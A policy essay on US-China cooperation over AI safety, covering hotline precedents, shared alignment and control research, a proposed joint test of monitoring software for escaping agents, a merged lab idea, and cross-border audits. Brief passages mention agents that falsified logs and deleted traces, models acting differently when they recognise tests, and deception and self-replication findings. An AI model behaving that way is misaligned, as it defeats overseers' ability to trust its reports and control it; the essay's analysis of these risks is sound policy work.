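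Japan was in touch with the IAEA on the day of the earthquake that wrecked the Fukushima plant in 2011. But in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium that appeared to come from the southern Urals, Russia denied being the source and no other government accepted responsibility. The levels that reached Europe were too low to endanger health, so a state could argue that it had no duty to report. The convention gives nobody the right to inspect a suspected site. Instruments abroad can at least detect radiation, which puts some pressure on a government that stays silent, but a neighbouring country may have nothing to measure if an AI agent deletes its traces.

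### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In September 1987 Washington and Moscow agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange the notices required by arms-control treaties, such as warnings of missile launches. The American centre is in the State Department and the Russian one is in the Ministry of Defence. The State Department's *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day, written procedures for each kind of message, and technical specialists who run the equipment. An officer who reads Russian is always on duty, as the treaty requires.

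The staff also send each other maintenance messages and occasional notices that no treaty requires. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, a person at each end tests the line every two hours, so an officer who receives a message has probably been in contact with the other side within that time.

The practice proved useful on 11 September 2001, when a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon and cut normal military communications with Russia just as the United States was raising the alert level of its forces. TIME reports that the centre's line still worked, and the United States used it to tell Russia's Ministry of Defence that the alert was "not directed at Russia". Russia did not raise its own alert level in response, though its officials could also have guessed the reason for the US alert from television coverage of the attacks.

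Washington and Moscow extended the link to cybersecurity incidents in 2013. Such notices were still part of the American centre's work in December 2024, according to *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NNRRC)* (Gamberini, 2024). Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe the centres have proved their worth but concede that their effect is hard to measure.

### The calls to Beijing

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided off the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed at a Chinese base with 24 people aboard. A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but the two governments handled the crisis mainly through the American embassy and China's foreign ministry. In The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026), the ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalls that the ministry was not accepting his calls and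 that its urgent summons came at about nine that evening. In ADST's oral history *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then a senior State Department official, says the first meeting was at 7 p.m., almost 12 hours after the collision. Taipei Times (2001) reported that Prueher complained the next day that the crew had been out of contact for more than 32 hours. China released the crew after 11 days.

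Johnson gives mostly practical reasons. It was a Sunday morning, senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day, and China apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre. When officials did respond, they had little power to settle anything. The foreign ministry promised access to the crew, but the military did not feel bound by this. Talks then almost stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, because he had not delegated the matter.

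At a seminar in Beijing several years later, Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, learned that the navy, the army, the governor and others in Hainan had sent the capital five reports, no two of which agreed. Chinese participants told him that officials had not worked out what to do. They also showed him a new crisis management system.

Tang Jiaxuan, China's foreign minister at the time, instead blamed Washington. In memoirs quoted by The Wire China, he wrote that China had repeatedly asked the United States to stop its reconnaissance flights and that Washington "turned a deaf ear". From that point of view, an American demand for quick communication after a collision would look rather self-serving, because a hotline that made close encounters safer would also make the flights easier to continue.

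The two countries lost several days to the silence in 2001, but it does not seem to have brought them close to fighting. Blair told the defence secretary that the pilot had not been acting on orders, partly because Blair saw none of the other intelligence signs of a planned operation. AI incidents may produce less evidence of that kind.

The American and Chinese defence ministries agreed in February 2008 to set up their telephone link, which needs 48 hours' notice, and the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the first call that April. In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed on a hotline for cybercrime. Its written purpose was limited to disputes over requests for help with investigations. The ministerial dialogue that contained it ended within two years, and there is no publicly known case of anyone using the hotline in a crisis.

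On 4 February 2023 American jets shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The Pentagon immediately requested a call between the defence ministers, but China declined, CNN (2023) reported. China's defence ministry said the shootdown "did not create the due atmosphere" for talks between the militaries, according to Mo's *China rejects US call for phone talks* (2023). The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* concludes that China is suspicious of hotlines and uninterested in them. The ministry's own explanation was narrower, since it objected to talking after this particular use of force. Either way, refusing the call was a form of protest, as was Beijing's cancellation of several military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

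### What the working channels had in common

The table compares the channels on four features. The 2001 row describes the ordinary diplomatic route, because that is where the calls went unanswered.

| Channel | Routine use in calm times | Technical staff at both ends | Written triggers | Authority to answer | Crisis record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow-Washington line, 1963 | Tests | Yes | "Time of emergency" only | Leaders, with prompt delivery required | Used in 1967 and ten later Cold War episodes |
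| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | Annual meetings | Naval officers | Detailed rules | The navies | Regular review of incidents, with fewer of them at first |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | Standing contact points | Nuclear authorities | Yes, but each state judges | Named national authorities | Japan reported in 2011, nobody did in 2017 |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Constant | Yes, day and night | Yes, with room for other messages | Duty officers can receive and pass on messages | Used on 11 September 2001 |
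| Embassy and foreign ministry, 2001 | Ordinary diplomacy | No duty desk in Beijing | None | Unclear until Jiang decided | First meeting after about 12 hours |
| US-China defence link, 2008 | Occasional calls | Unclear | None published | Ministers, with political approval | China declined the call in 2023 |
| US-China cyber hotline, 2015 | Little | Officials handling cybercrime | Narrow | Ministries | No known use |

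Hotline use in a crisis correlated most closely with having staff on duty and a clear route to someone who could answer. Written triggers mattered less. The 1963 line had almost none, and no treaty required the message of 11 September. But triggers generate regular traffic, which keeps staff in practice, and they make silence harder to excuse. When China declined the 2023 call, Washington could not point to any published rule that required Beijing to answer.

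Routine use of hotlines helped when specialists handled it. Simon and Simon worry that Kosygin weakened the leaders' line as an emergency signal by treating it as an ordinary diplomatic tool. According to FAS, American negotiators had wanted to reserve the line for emergencies so that other uses would not make it less effective. Regular contact need not weaken the signal if duty officers talk every day and leaders only rarely. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also want Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking".

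Seven cases are too few to prove much. Among them, the clearest crisis successes involve Washington and Moscow, while all the failures to answer a call involve Beijing. The difference could come from the design of the channels, from fear after the Cuban missile crisis, or from how each government thinks about crises. Causation may also run the other way, because governments that already want to talk are more likely to pay to staff a hotline overnight.

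Comparing the two Chinese cases with each other avoids part of this problem. In 2001 Beijing had no coherent account of the collision and nobody ready to speak for the government. A staffed desk with clear authority could have helped. By 2023 Beijing had a crisis system and a telephone link, and it knew who was calling and why, but it chose not to answer, and more equipment would not have changed that decision.

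## Joint laboratories and shared research on AI safety

American and Chinese scientists do a great deal of AI research together, even when their governments are not talking. They co-wrote more than 46,000 AI papers in about ten years, more than scientists from any other pair of countries, according to The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025).

The pattern is similar in AI safety, as Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) show in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They counted the foreign co-authors of safety papers with at least one American author. China overtook Britain as the most common partner in 2017 and has stayed ahead since, though they left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete. Most American safety papers had no foreign co-author.

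China also has more safety research to share than it used to. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts 6,772 English-language articles with a Chinese author from 2019 to 2024, against 11,829 with an American one. Chinese output grew by 365 percent over the period and American output by 66 percent. The research group Concordia AI found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly another 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Chinese companies are less forthcoming, with only five of the ten leading developers publishing safety test results with any model over the past year.

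Proposals for closer cooperation differ mainly in how much each country would have to hand over. The mildest would have both countries publish their safety research, and the most ambitious would merge two of the world's leading AI companies.

### Publishing alignment research

Before the September 2026 talks, the Center for American Progress proposed that the United States and China jointly declare research on alignment and control a public good and commit to publishing it. Control research is the study of how to keep an AI system from doing harm even if its aims are wrong, for example by monitoring it and limiting what it can access. Companies, universities and governments already pay for this work and employ the researchers, so publishing it would cost little. The think tank would share nothing else and wants American companies to keep guarding their other technology.

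The think tank argues that safety techniques give no country or company a lasting competitive advantage. A developer that keeps a good technique to itself only raises the chance that someone else builds a model nobody can control. The United States might therefore gain from publishing even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could build the techniques into open-weight models used worldwide. Neither side would have to check that the other was complying, and the United States could start without an agreement.

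The claim about competitive advantage is doubtful, because some safety techniques also make models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A model writes several answers to the same question, and people choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

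If people prefer a refusal over a recipe for poison, the model learns to refuse. But people also prefer clear, relevant answers, so the model gets better at ordinary work too. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from an ordinary model more than 100 times its size. A company that had kept RLHF secret would have had a large commercial advantage.

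RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives other examples. Developers can use a test of a model's hacking ability to train it to hack better. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs. These designs are no safer, but they help developers who are short of advanced chips, including Chinese developers affected by American export controls. RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of these things themselves, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter if AI progress speeds up.

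RAND also worries that better "seatbelts and brakes" for AI would let Chinese organisations move faster with it. An army is more likely to put AI into a weapon if the AI usually obeys, but that may not be reliable enough. The same argument applies to American safety research used by the American military, so it is partly an argument against making AI reliable at all.

These objections don't defeat the proposal, but they make it harder to say which research it covers. A method for noticing that a model is deceiving its operators should be easy to publish. But if a company invented a training method that made a model both more honest and better at programming, it would be tempted to keep the method as a trade secret. Control research needs some discretion because a full description of a monitoring system could help somebody evade it. Developers could publish the general method and its results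 while keeping their own systems' settings private.

Some researchers would publish far more. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. "Total research transparency" is one of the four principles of their deal, according to a summary of an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An employee of METR, the nonprofit that studied the Hugging Face attack, writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that such transparency would let outsiders see how companies had trained their models. This would make it much harder to hide secret loyalties in systems that governments rely on, but the companies would lose extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead. The employee expects a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors.

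Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such a deal would attract Beijing by offering access to American research, which Washington would be least willing to grant. Publishing research would also help anyone running a secret project, who could use every new algorithm without contributing any. The Center for American Progress's proposal avoids most of these problems by excluding capability research.

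### Exchanging methods between experts

Experts can also compare methods privately. MacCarthy and Schonander want the official dialogue to be a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiations. Each delegation would include senior officials and technical experts. They would discuss cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures, but not export controls, open-source policy or access to American models.

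*Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) gives an example of what the United States could gain. A recent evaluation found that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests for help with bioweapons less reliably than American models did. An American engineer could explain how her company trains and checks such refusals without handing over its model. The explanation might still include some useful training techniques, so somebody would have to decide beforehand what she could say.

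Unofficial meetings of this kind have produced modest results. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. It has produced three reports on terminology. MacCarthy and Schonander say these meetings helped prepare the official talks in Geneva in 2024. The terminology is still useful because the governments have not yet agreed on basic definitions.

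RAND recommends avoiding technical matters altogether and discussing how to manage risks, where to draw red lines and how to run a safety institute. It points out that the United States could learn from China here, because all three Chinese AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of incident reporting.

The best-known precedent for sharing a safety method with an enemy is the permissive action link, a device that stops anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs. Bucknall and colleagues explain that both countries clearly benefited from preventing an accidental war, and that the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything important about the weapons. RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already knew each other.

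American experts had no such history with their counterparts in China and Pakistan, which hindered cooperation with both countries even though circumstances otherwise favoured it. American officials also feared that better locks would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to readiness.

The lock on a bomb is a separate part, so an engineer can explain it without explaining the bomb. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is different because it changes the model itself. Software that monitors a model from outside is more like the lock, so it is a better subject for an exchange between rivals.

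### The risks in each area of research

Bucknall and colleagues consider what could go wrong when rivals do safety research together, and they identify four risks:

- The research makes AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways.
- The rival gains more than its partner does, which is a particular worry for whichever country is ahead.
- The work exposes other national secrets. For example, scientists who study how AI could attack a power grid may need to know how the grid is defended.
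- A partner uses the project to cause harm, perhaps by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

The paper considers these risks in four areas of research. Verification research develops ways to check claims about AI, such as how much compute a developer used to train a model. Work on protocols produces written procedures and standards, including rules for reporting incidents. Work on infrastructure provides the computers and software that researchers use. Evaluation research develops methods for testing models.

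| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposure of secrets | Opportunity for harm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Mostly unlikely | Mostly avoidable, if the parties check only claims they already know | Possible, as inspectors may see a data centre's hardware and security | A backdoor could let one party fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Low, since they record existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable with the right choice of subject | No direct access to AI systems, but states may bend standards to their own advantage | Less difficult |
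| Infrastructure | Possible, since general tools also speed up other research | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computers, or backdoors | More difficult |
| Evaluation | Unlikely directly, though developers may train towards the test | Real, if experts share ways to draw out a model's full abilities | High for hacking tests, low for tests of bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint testing | More difficult |

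The methods in the evaluation row can improve a model as well as measure it, because evaluators have to draw out a model's best performance or they may miss a dangerous ability. For instance, telling models to "think step by step" improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A rival can use such techniques immediately.

Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation in the harder areas. They say they did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area, which limits what a government can conclude from their judgments. Protocols are low-risk largely because they record what both sides already know, so they won't solve open technical problems. The four areas also don't include the training methods that make a model's aims safer, which are the main subject of the proposals to share alignment research.

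Verification research has an encouraging precedent in nuclear arms control. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but by 1988 it had still not taken effect, and the two countries disagreed about how to measure the explosions. That year, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. The two governments then agreed on new verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. The measurements settled a dispute that diplomats had been unable to settle, without requiring either government to reveal how its weapons worked.

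Daniel Castro, in an opinion article for China Daily, prefers the example of US and former Soviet laboratories, whose scientists worked together on reactor safety and the security of nuclear material. He wants the same scientific cooperation on AI, without shared laws. ITIF, a Washington think tank, summarises his list as joint research, incident reporting and red-team testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses.

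Much of this work came after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, although Castro places it in the Cold War. Russia was then short of money, and the United States paid for a good deal of the equipment. The work improved security at many Russian nuclear sites until Russia ended most of the cooperation in late 2014, the year it annexed Crimea. China is not short of money and would want to be treated as an equal, so the 1988 experiment is probably the closer model.

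### An example: a shared test for monitoring software

American and Chinese universities could together build a test for software that watches AI agents and raises an alarm when one tries to leave its permitted environment. After the Hugging Face attack, both governments have a reason to want such software to work. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluating control systems carries less risk than evaluating the models themselves.

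The researchers would create a simulated company network and collect records of AI agents working on it, including some agents that break the rules. Each country would run its own monitoring software on the records and measure how many violations it caught and false alarms it raised. The two teams would share the test but not their monitoring software or models.

A better monitor wouldn't make an agent more capable. It might lead companies to use agents in more places, but many would do so anyway with worse monitoring. So the project would probably add little to AI's dangerous capabilities.

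The country with the weaker monitors would gain more from the project. This need not worry its rival, because the gain would mostly come from stopping runaway agents, some of which might otherwise end up in the rival's networks. The seatbelt objection still has some force if armies use the same software to supervise military agents.

Exposure of secrets is a more serious problem. A ministry's real records would make the best test, but they would also show how it defends itself. The imaginary network avoids this but is somewhat less realistic.

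The main opportunity for harm comes from sharing results. If either team knew exactly which violations the other's software missed, its country's spy agency could use the list. Each team could therefore keep the details private and share only its overall scores. The other team would then have to take the scores on trust, unless the project developed a way to check them. The shared code could also contain a backdoor, so the teams should publish it, pay outsiders to find flaws and run it on isolated computers. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar precautions for verification tools.

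On balance, the project looks safe enough to try and cheap enough for ordinary research grants to cover. The scientific case for it is weaker, because the agents in July falsified logs, and software that does well on recorded examples may still miss a more capable agent that is trying to hide.

### A joint institute for safety research only

A permanent institute would require a larger commitment. The National Interest's *Can the U.S. and China Cooperate on AI?* proposes an International AI Safety Institute that the United States and China would fund jointly and staff with leading researchers from around the world. The researchers would choose their own methods, while officials and safety experts would keep them focused on the most pressing problems. All the research would be open, but each country would keep its companies' models secret and go on competing to build better ones.

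The model for a joint laboratory is the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), which the United States and the Soviet Union founded in 1972, while the United States was fighting Soviet-backed North Vietnam. It followed years of talks involving Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier who used the hotline in 1967. Some officials feared that the institute would attract spies, but the National Interest's article says espionage never became a major problem because the institute did no secret research.

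IIASA still exists, although the Soviet Union, one of its founders, does not, and it now studies subjects such as migration and biodiversity. The Reagan administration withdrew American government funding in 1982, but the American membership survived because a private academy took it over. An AI institute would need a similar backup funder, since running frontier models costs far more than studying migration.

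The institute would also need models to study. Some safety research requires very large models and a lot of compute, which is why Bucknall and colleagues discuss a shared research cluster, comparable to the CERN physics laboratory. A cluster would fall into their more difficult category, because anyone who can run large safety experiments on it can also use it for other large experiments.

The institute could do some of its research without asking anyone to reveal secrets, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight and it could examine their internals directly. American companies could then test the institute's methods privately on their own closed models and report whether they worked. The reports would be hard to check, but a company would have little reason to claim that a free safety technique worked if it had failed.

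The National Interest's article includes a weaker version, in which each government funds safety research in its own country and the scientists meet at an annual conference. This would be easier to start and would leave no joint laboratory to close when relations worsened, but it would do less to get scientists from the two countries working on the same problem at the same time.

Several other proposals have similar names, including a Joint AI Safety Laboratory and a Multinational AGI Consortium. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats such projects partly as an incentive, because a state might sign an AI treaty to share in the research. The incentive is stronger if the laboratory builds powerful AI than if it only makes AI safer, because a safety laboratory would publish its results for everyone, including states that hadn't signed.

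### OpenSeek, a merged frontier laboratory

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would have the two countries build the most advanced AI together. They suggest merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, into a laboratory that might be called OpenSeek. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A race for AI supremacy is dangerous. The loser could face annihilation in a war, so a country that is falling behind may attack before it is too late.
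2. Giving up advanced AI would cost too much, because the same models that could guide weapons could also cure diseases and create wealth.
3. A model is computer code, which anyone can copy at almost no cost. If the leader shares its model, the other country catches up at once.
4. A promise to share is not credible, because a country could build a better model in secret and hand over a worse one.
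5. The two countries should therefore own the best AI laboratory in the world together. As long as it stays the best, each knows that it has the best model available.
6. They must also split the world's inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally. A country with the best model and hardly any chips would still be far behind.

Both governments would direct their AI spending to OpenSeek, which would hire the best researchers from both countries at the highest pay. The researchers would share their ideas freely. OpenSeek would build one base model, and each country would get a version adapted to its own politics and values. Goldstein and Salib also expect the laboratory to be more careful than two competitors, because neither government would have to cut back on safety to keep up with the other.

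The paper starts from a real danger, though it acknowledges that experts disagree about whether a country could destroy a rival's AI without starting a full-scale war. Its next claim is weaker, because countries have options between racing and giving up AI. For example, they could slow the most dangerous research while everyone keeps using existing models. *AI 2040* describes an agreement of roughly that kind.

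Sharing a model wouldn't make two countries equal, even though copying it costs almost nothing. A military also needs data, trained staff and equipment that can use the model, and one country may be much better at providing these than the other. The national versions could also differ. If either government trained its version for war, the other might never see the result.

Splitting the chips would be harder than sharing the model. American companies have many more advanced chips than Chinese companies do, so the United States would have to supply China or leave many of its own chips idle. The split would also need constant adjustment as both countries built data centres. And the chips that run a model can often train one too, so a country could claim to use its share only for inference while secretly using part of it to develop a better model.

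### A better model built in secret

Goldstein and Salib designed OpenSeek to deal with secret models, but a government could use OpenSeek itself to build one. The United States, for example, could run a secret laboratory at home that started from OpenSeek's base model, which it would hold legally, and learned from American researchers who worked at OpenSeek. The laboratory would not have to share its own discoveries in return. It would need to improve only a little on OpenSeek's work to have the best model in the world. China could do the same, and each government would suspect the other of doing it.

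The best reply is that a secret laboratory would lack people and chips if both governments really put their best researchers and most of their compute into OpenSeek. The absence of a few hundred researchers would also be harder to hide than a file. This reply is good as long as progress depends on scarce people and enormous training runs. If AI systems start doing most of the research, it becomes much weaker, because a government could replace the missing researchers with copies of OpenSeek's own model.

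The better model could also be built openly. Merging one American company with one Chinese company would leave all the others in business, and any of them could overtake OpenSeek. Goldstein and Salib rely on government money and favourable regulation to keep OpenSeek ahead. If those failed, Washington would have to restrain or absorb America's most successful AI companies, which would be a lot to ask for the sake of an agreement with China.

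To be confident that OpenSeek was the best laboratory, each government would need to know where the other's advanced chips were and how they were being used. The merger was supposed to avoid this verification problem. If the two countries could monitor each other's chips that closely, they could also enforce a simpler agreement, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and keep their companies separate. OpenSeek would still spread the benefits of AI more evenly than a limit would, but it would no longer be the only credible way to end the race.

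Neither government has shown much sign of wanting to go this far. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* do not expect the official talks to cover technological cooperation. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In such a race, the country ahead sees a merger as giving away its advantage, and the country behind may prefer to wait.

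Goldstein and Salib end by recalling that Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev at the 1985 Geneva summit whether their countries would cooperate if aliens invaded. Gorbachev eventually said yes. The same summit also led to ITER, a fusion reactor that the United States, Russia, China and other partners are building together in France. The partners have kept working together through years of very bad relations, but Bucknall and colleagues note that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. A fusion reactor is still worth having if it arrives late, but OpenSeek would lose its purpose as soon as it fell behind, because each government would again have a reason to build a better model of its own.

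## Testing and auditing models across borders

As long as American and Chinese companies build their models separately, each government has to deal with systems it did not make and mostly cannot examine. It could rely on tests that others run, but only if it has good reason to believe the results.

### What an audit involves

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors with access to non-public information two jobs: checking a developer's safety and security claims, and comparing its systems and practices with relevant standards. Testing the model is only part of this, because a company's public chatbot could pass every test while the company runs a more dangerous model internally or stores its weights (a model's trained parameters) where a thief could copy them.

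How much auditors learn depends on what the company lets them see. With black-box access, they can only question the model, usually through its public interface, and read its answers. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights and internal computations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) also covers "outside-the-box" access, which means access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results.

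Internal documents can reveal that a company published its good test results and left out the bad ones. Auditors who have the model's weights can retrain a copy to find out what it would do if someone removed its refusals. Training records show what data the model learned from, and records of computing use may expose an undisclosed training run.

To measure hacking ability, testers have a model attack a practice server and see whether it can get in and find a hidden piece of text. To measure biological skill, they may give it a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and ask what went wrong. Other testers write prompts meant to get past the model's safeguards. Auditors also need a version with the safeguards switched off, because they can't judge what a model is able to do from a refusal.

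Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. The costs in the table are their own loose estimates.

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks with the interface and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Undisclosed models and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
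| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, staff interviews and partial access to the model's internals | Careless safety work and selective reporting | Long-running concealment and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to all models and records | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Very sophisticated deception and compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
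| 4, very high | Continuous checks, surprise inspections and hardware tests | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A pass at the first level means that competent testers spent a few weeks looking for a dangerous ability and did not find it. The model may still have the ability, which a better prompt might have revealed. A failure is more informative, because a working attack written by the model shows that it has the ability. Results also go out of date, sometimes within days, as companies change their models and the software around them.

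Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level of audit for frontier developers in general and the second for the most advanced. They think an agreement between the United States and China may need the fourth, because each government has to allow for active cheating by the other. Nobody can carry out a fourth-level audit today, but they suggest it might be possible in late 2027 if heavy investment begins soon. Dong (2026) agrees in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that checks on AI must be as adversarial as arms control, and warns that models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

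### What the institutes' joint tests found

The closest thing to an international testing system is a network of government institutes. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* dates the name change to a meeting in San Diego, after which Britain became the coordinator. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the network left China out at its launch, and China is still not a member.

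In the first joint exercise, in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same open-weight model, Llama-3.1 405B, the same set of school maths problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records scores of 96.4 percent in the American test and 89.9 percent in the Singaporean one. The institutes exchanged code and logs and found that their software read the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

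The gap was wider on a reading test, where the model scored 82.7 out of 100 with the American institute's carefully written prompt and 73.3 with the British institute's basic one. The difference came from how the institutes chose to write their instructions, not from a mistake.

The second exercise, in early 2025, covered ten languages. AI models marked other models' answers, and their marks looked fairly consistent across languages. But human speakers who checked the marks found errors, especially in languages with little training data, such as Telugu and Farsi, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). For the hacking tests, the institutes agreed on prompts and software beforehand, which saved a good deal of time.

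The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to post tweets from a file, where one of the tweets contains a password. The agent passes if it leaves the password out or checks with the user first. In English, the agents behaved safely in only about 40 percent of tasks, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. One AI grader disagreed with human reviewers in about 23 percent of cases and the other in about 28 percent, and in most languages they were too lenient. In separate hacking tests, the agents ran into faulty test machines on 13 to 40 percent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have been too low.

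The institutes belong to friendly governments and had no reason to cheat, yet their results differed until they compared their work in detail. American and Chinese testers would probably differ more at first, and each side might mistake an honest difference for bad faith.

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) count only three published joint testing exercises and examine who did what in each. The United States did not take part in the third. In all three, the institutes in charge ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks about fraud, but there is no record that it ran a model. China would be unlikely to accept a system in which it supplied test questions but others ran the models.

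Britain and the United States have also tested unreleased models together. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describe two cases from 2024. Although the countries are close allies, their institutes ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude and, for biology, published only the American results, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

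The network met in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, which explains how to choose comparable settings, score answers and keep logs. The guidance is public, so Chinese testers could follow it without joining the network.

### Shanghai's tests

China has its own testers. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of eight Chinese models, nine American ones and one French one in seven risk areas: hacking, biology and chemistry, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. A yellow line served as an early warning, and a red line marked a danger so serious that the developer should stop developing or offering the model until the risk was under control.

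No model crossed a red line in July 2025, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The researchers could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. These results are weak evidence about today's models because they predate Claude Mythos, which discovered unknown software flaws. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a February update, covers five of the areas but omits collusion, biology and chemistry.

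The researchers' choice of software may matter more for cooperation than their results. They used Inspect, a free testing tool from UK AISI that the international network also uses. Chinese and Western testers could therefore exchange test files and logs without waiting for their governments to agree on a format. The laboratory's head, Zhou Bowen, also leads China's working group on technical standards for AI safety, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, so the laboratory's methods may influence official tests.

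### Audit rules at home

China already requires companies to register and test models. Sheehan (2026) explains in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China's early rules mainly aimed to control what AI wrote and spread online. A model could satisfy such rules and still be good at hacking, so US officials could not rely on Chinese approval alone to judge whether a model is dangerous.

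In the United States, an Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits from January 2028. In September 2026 Anthropic voluntarily agreed to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could follow a model's development instead of testing only the finished product, but their value will depend on what they are allowed to see and whether they can publish it.

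Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that includes an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press. Amodei wants the law to require tests and outside audits of models above a compute threshold and to let the government block dangerous ones, according to a summary by CGAIG, a research centre at Fudan University.

Beijing has asked for such rules to be applied to American companies first. On 30 August 2026, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to Chinese state television, wrote that the United States must prove its companies are subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has mostly met this demand. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI,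 and the federal framework restricts American models while exempting Chinese open-weight ones.

That is a generous reading. The framework is secret and the Illinois audits have not begun, so Beijing has little to examine. The demand is partly a bargaining position, since the same post accused Washington of trying to impose an order that American companies had helped to define. But Washington could easily meet it by publishing the framework's testing rules and asking companies to release summaries of their audits. It could then ask the same of Chinese developers.

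### Running the same test at home

Both sides have shown some interest in going further. Bessent expects the official dialogue to cover methods for testing models before release. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, calls for joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. The Center for American Progress wants a working group to explore what China means by "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities.

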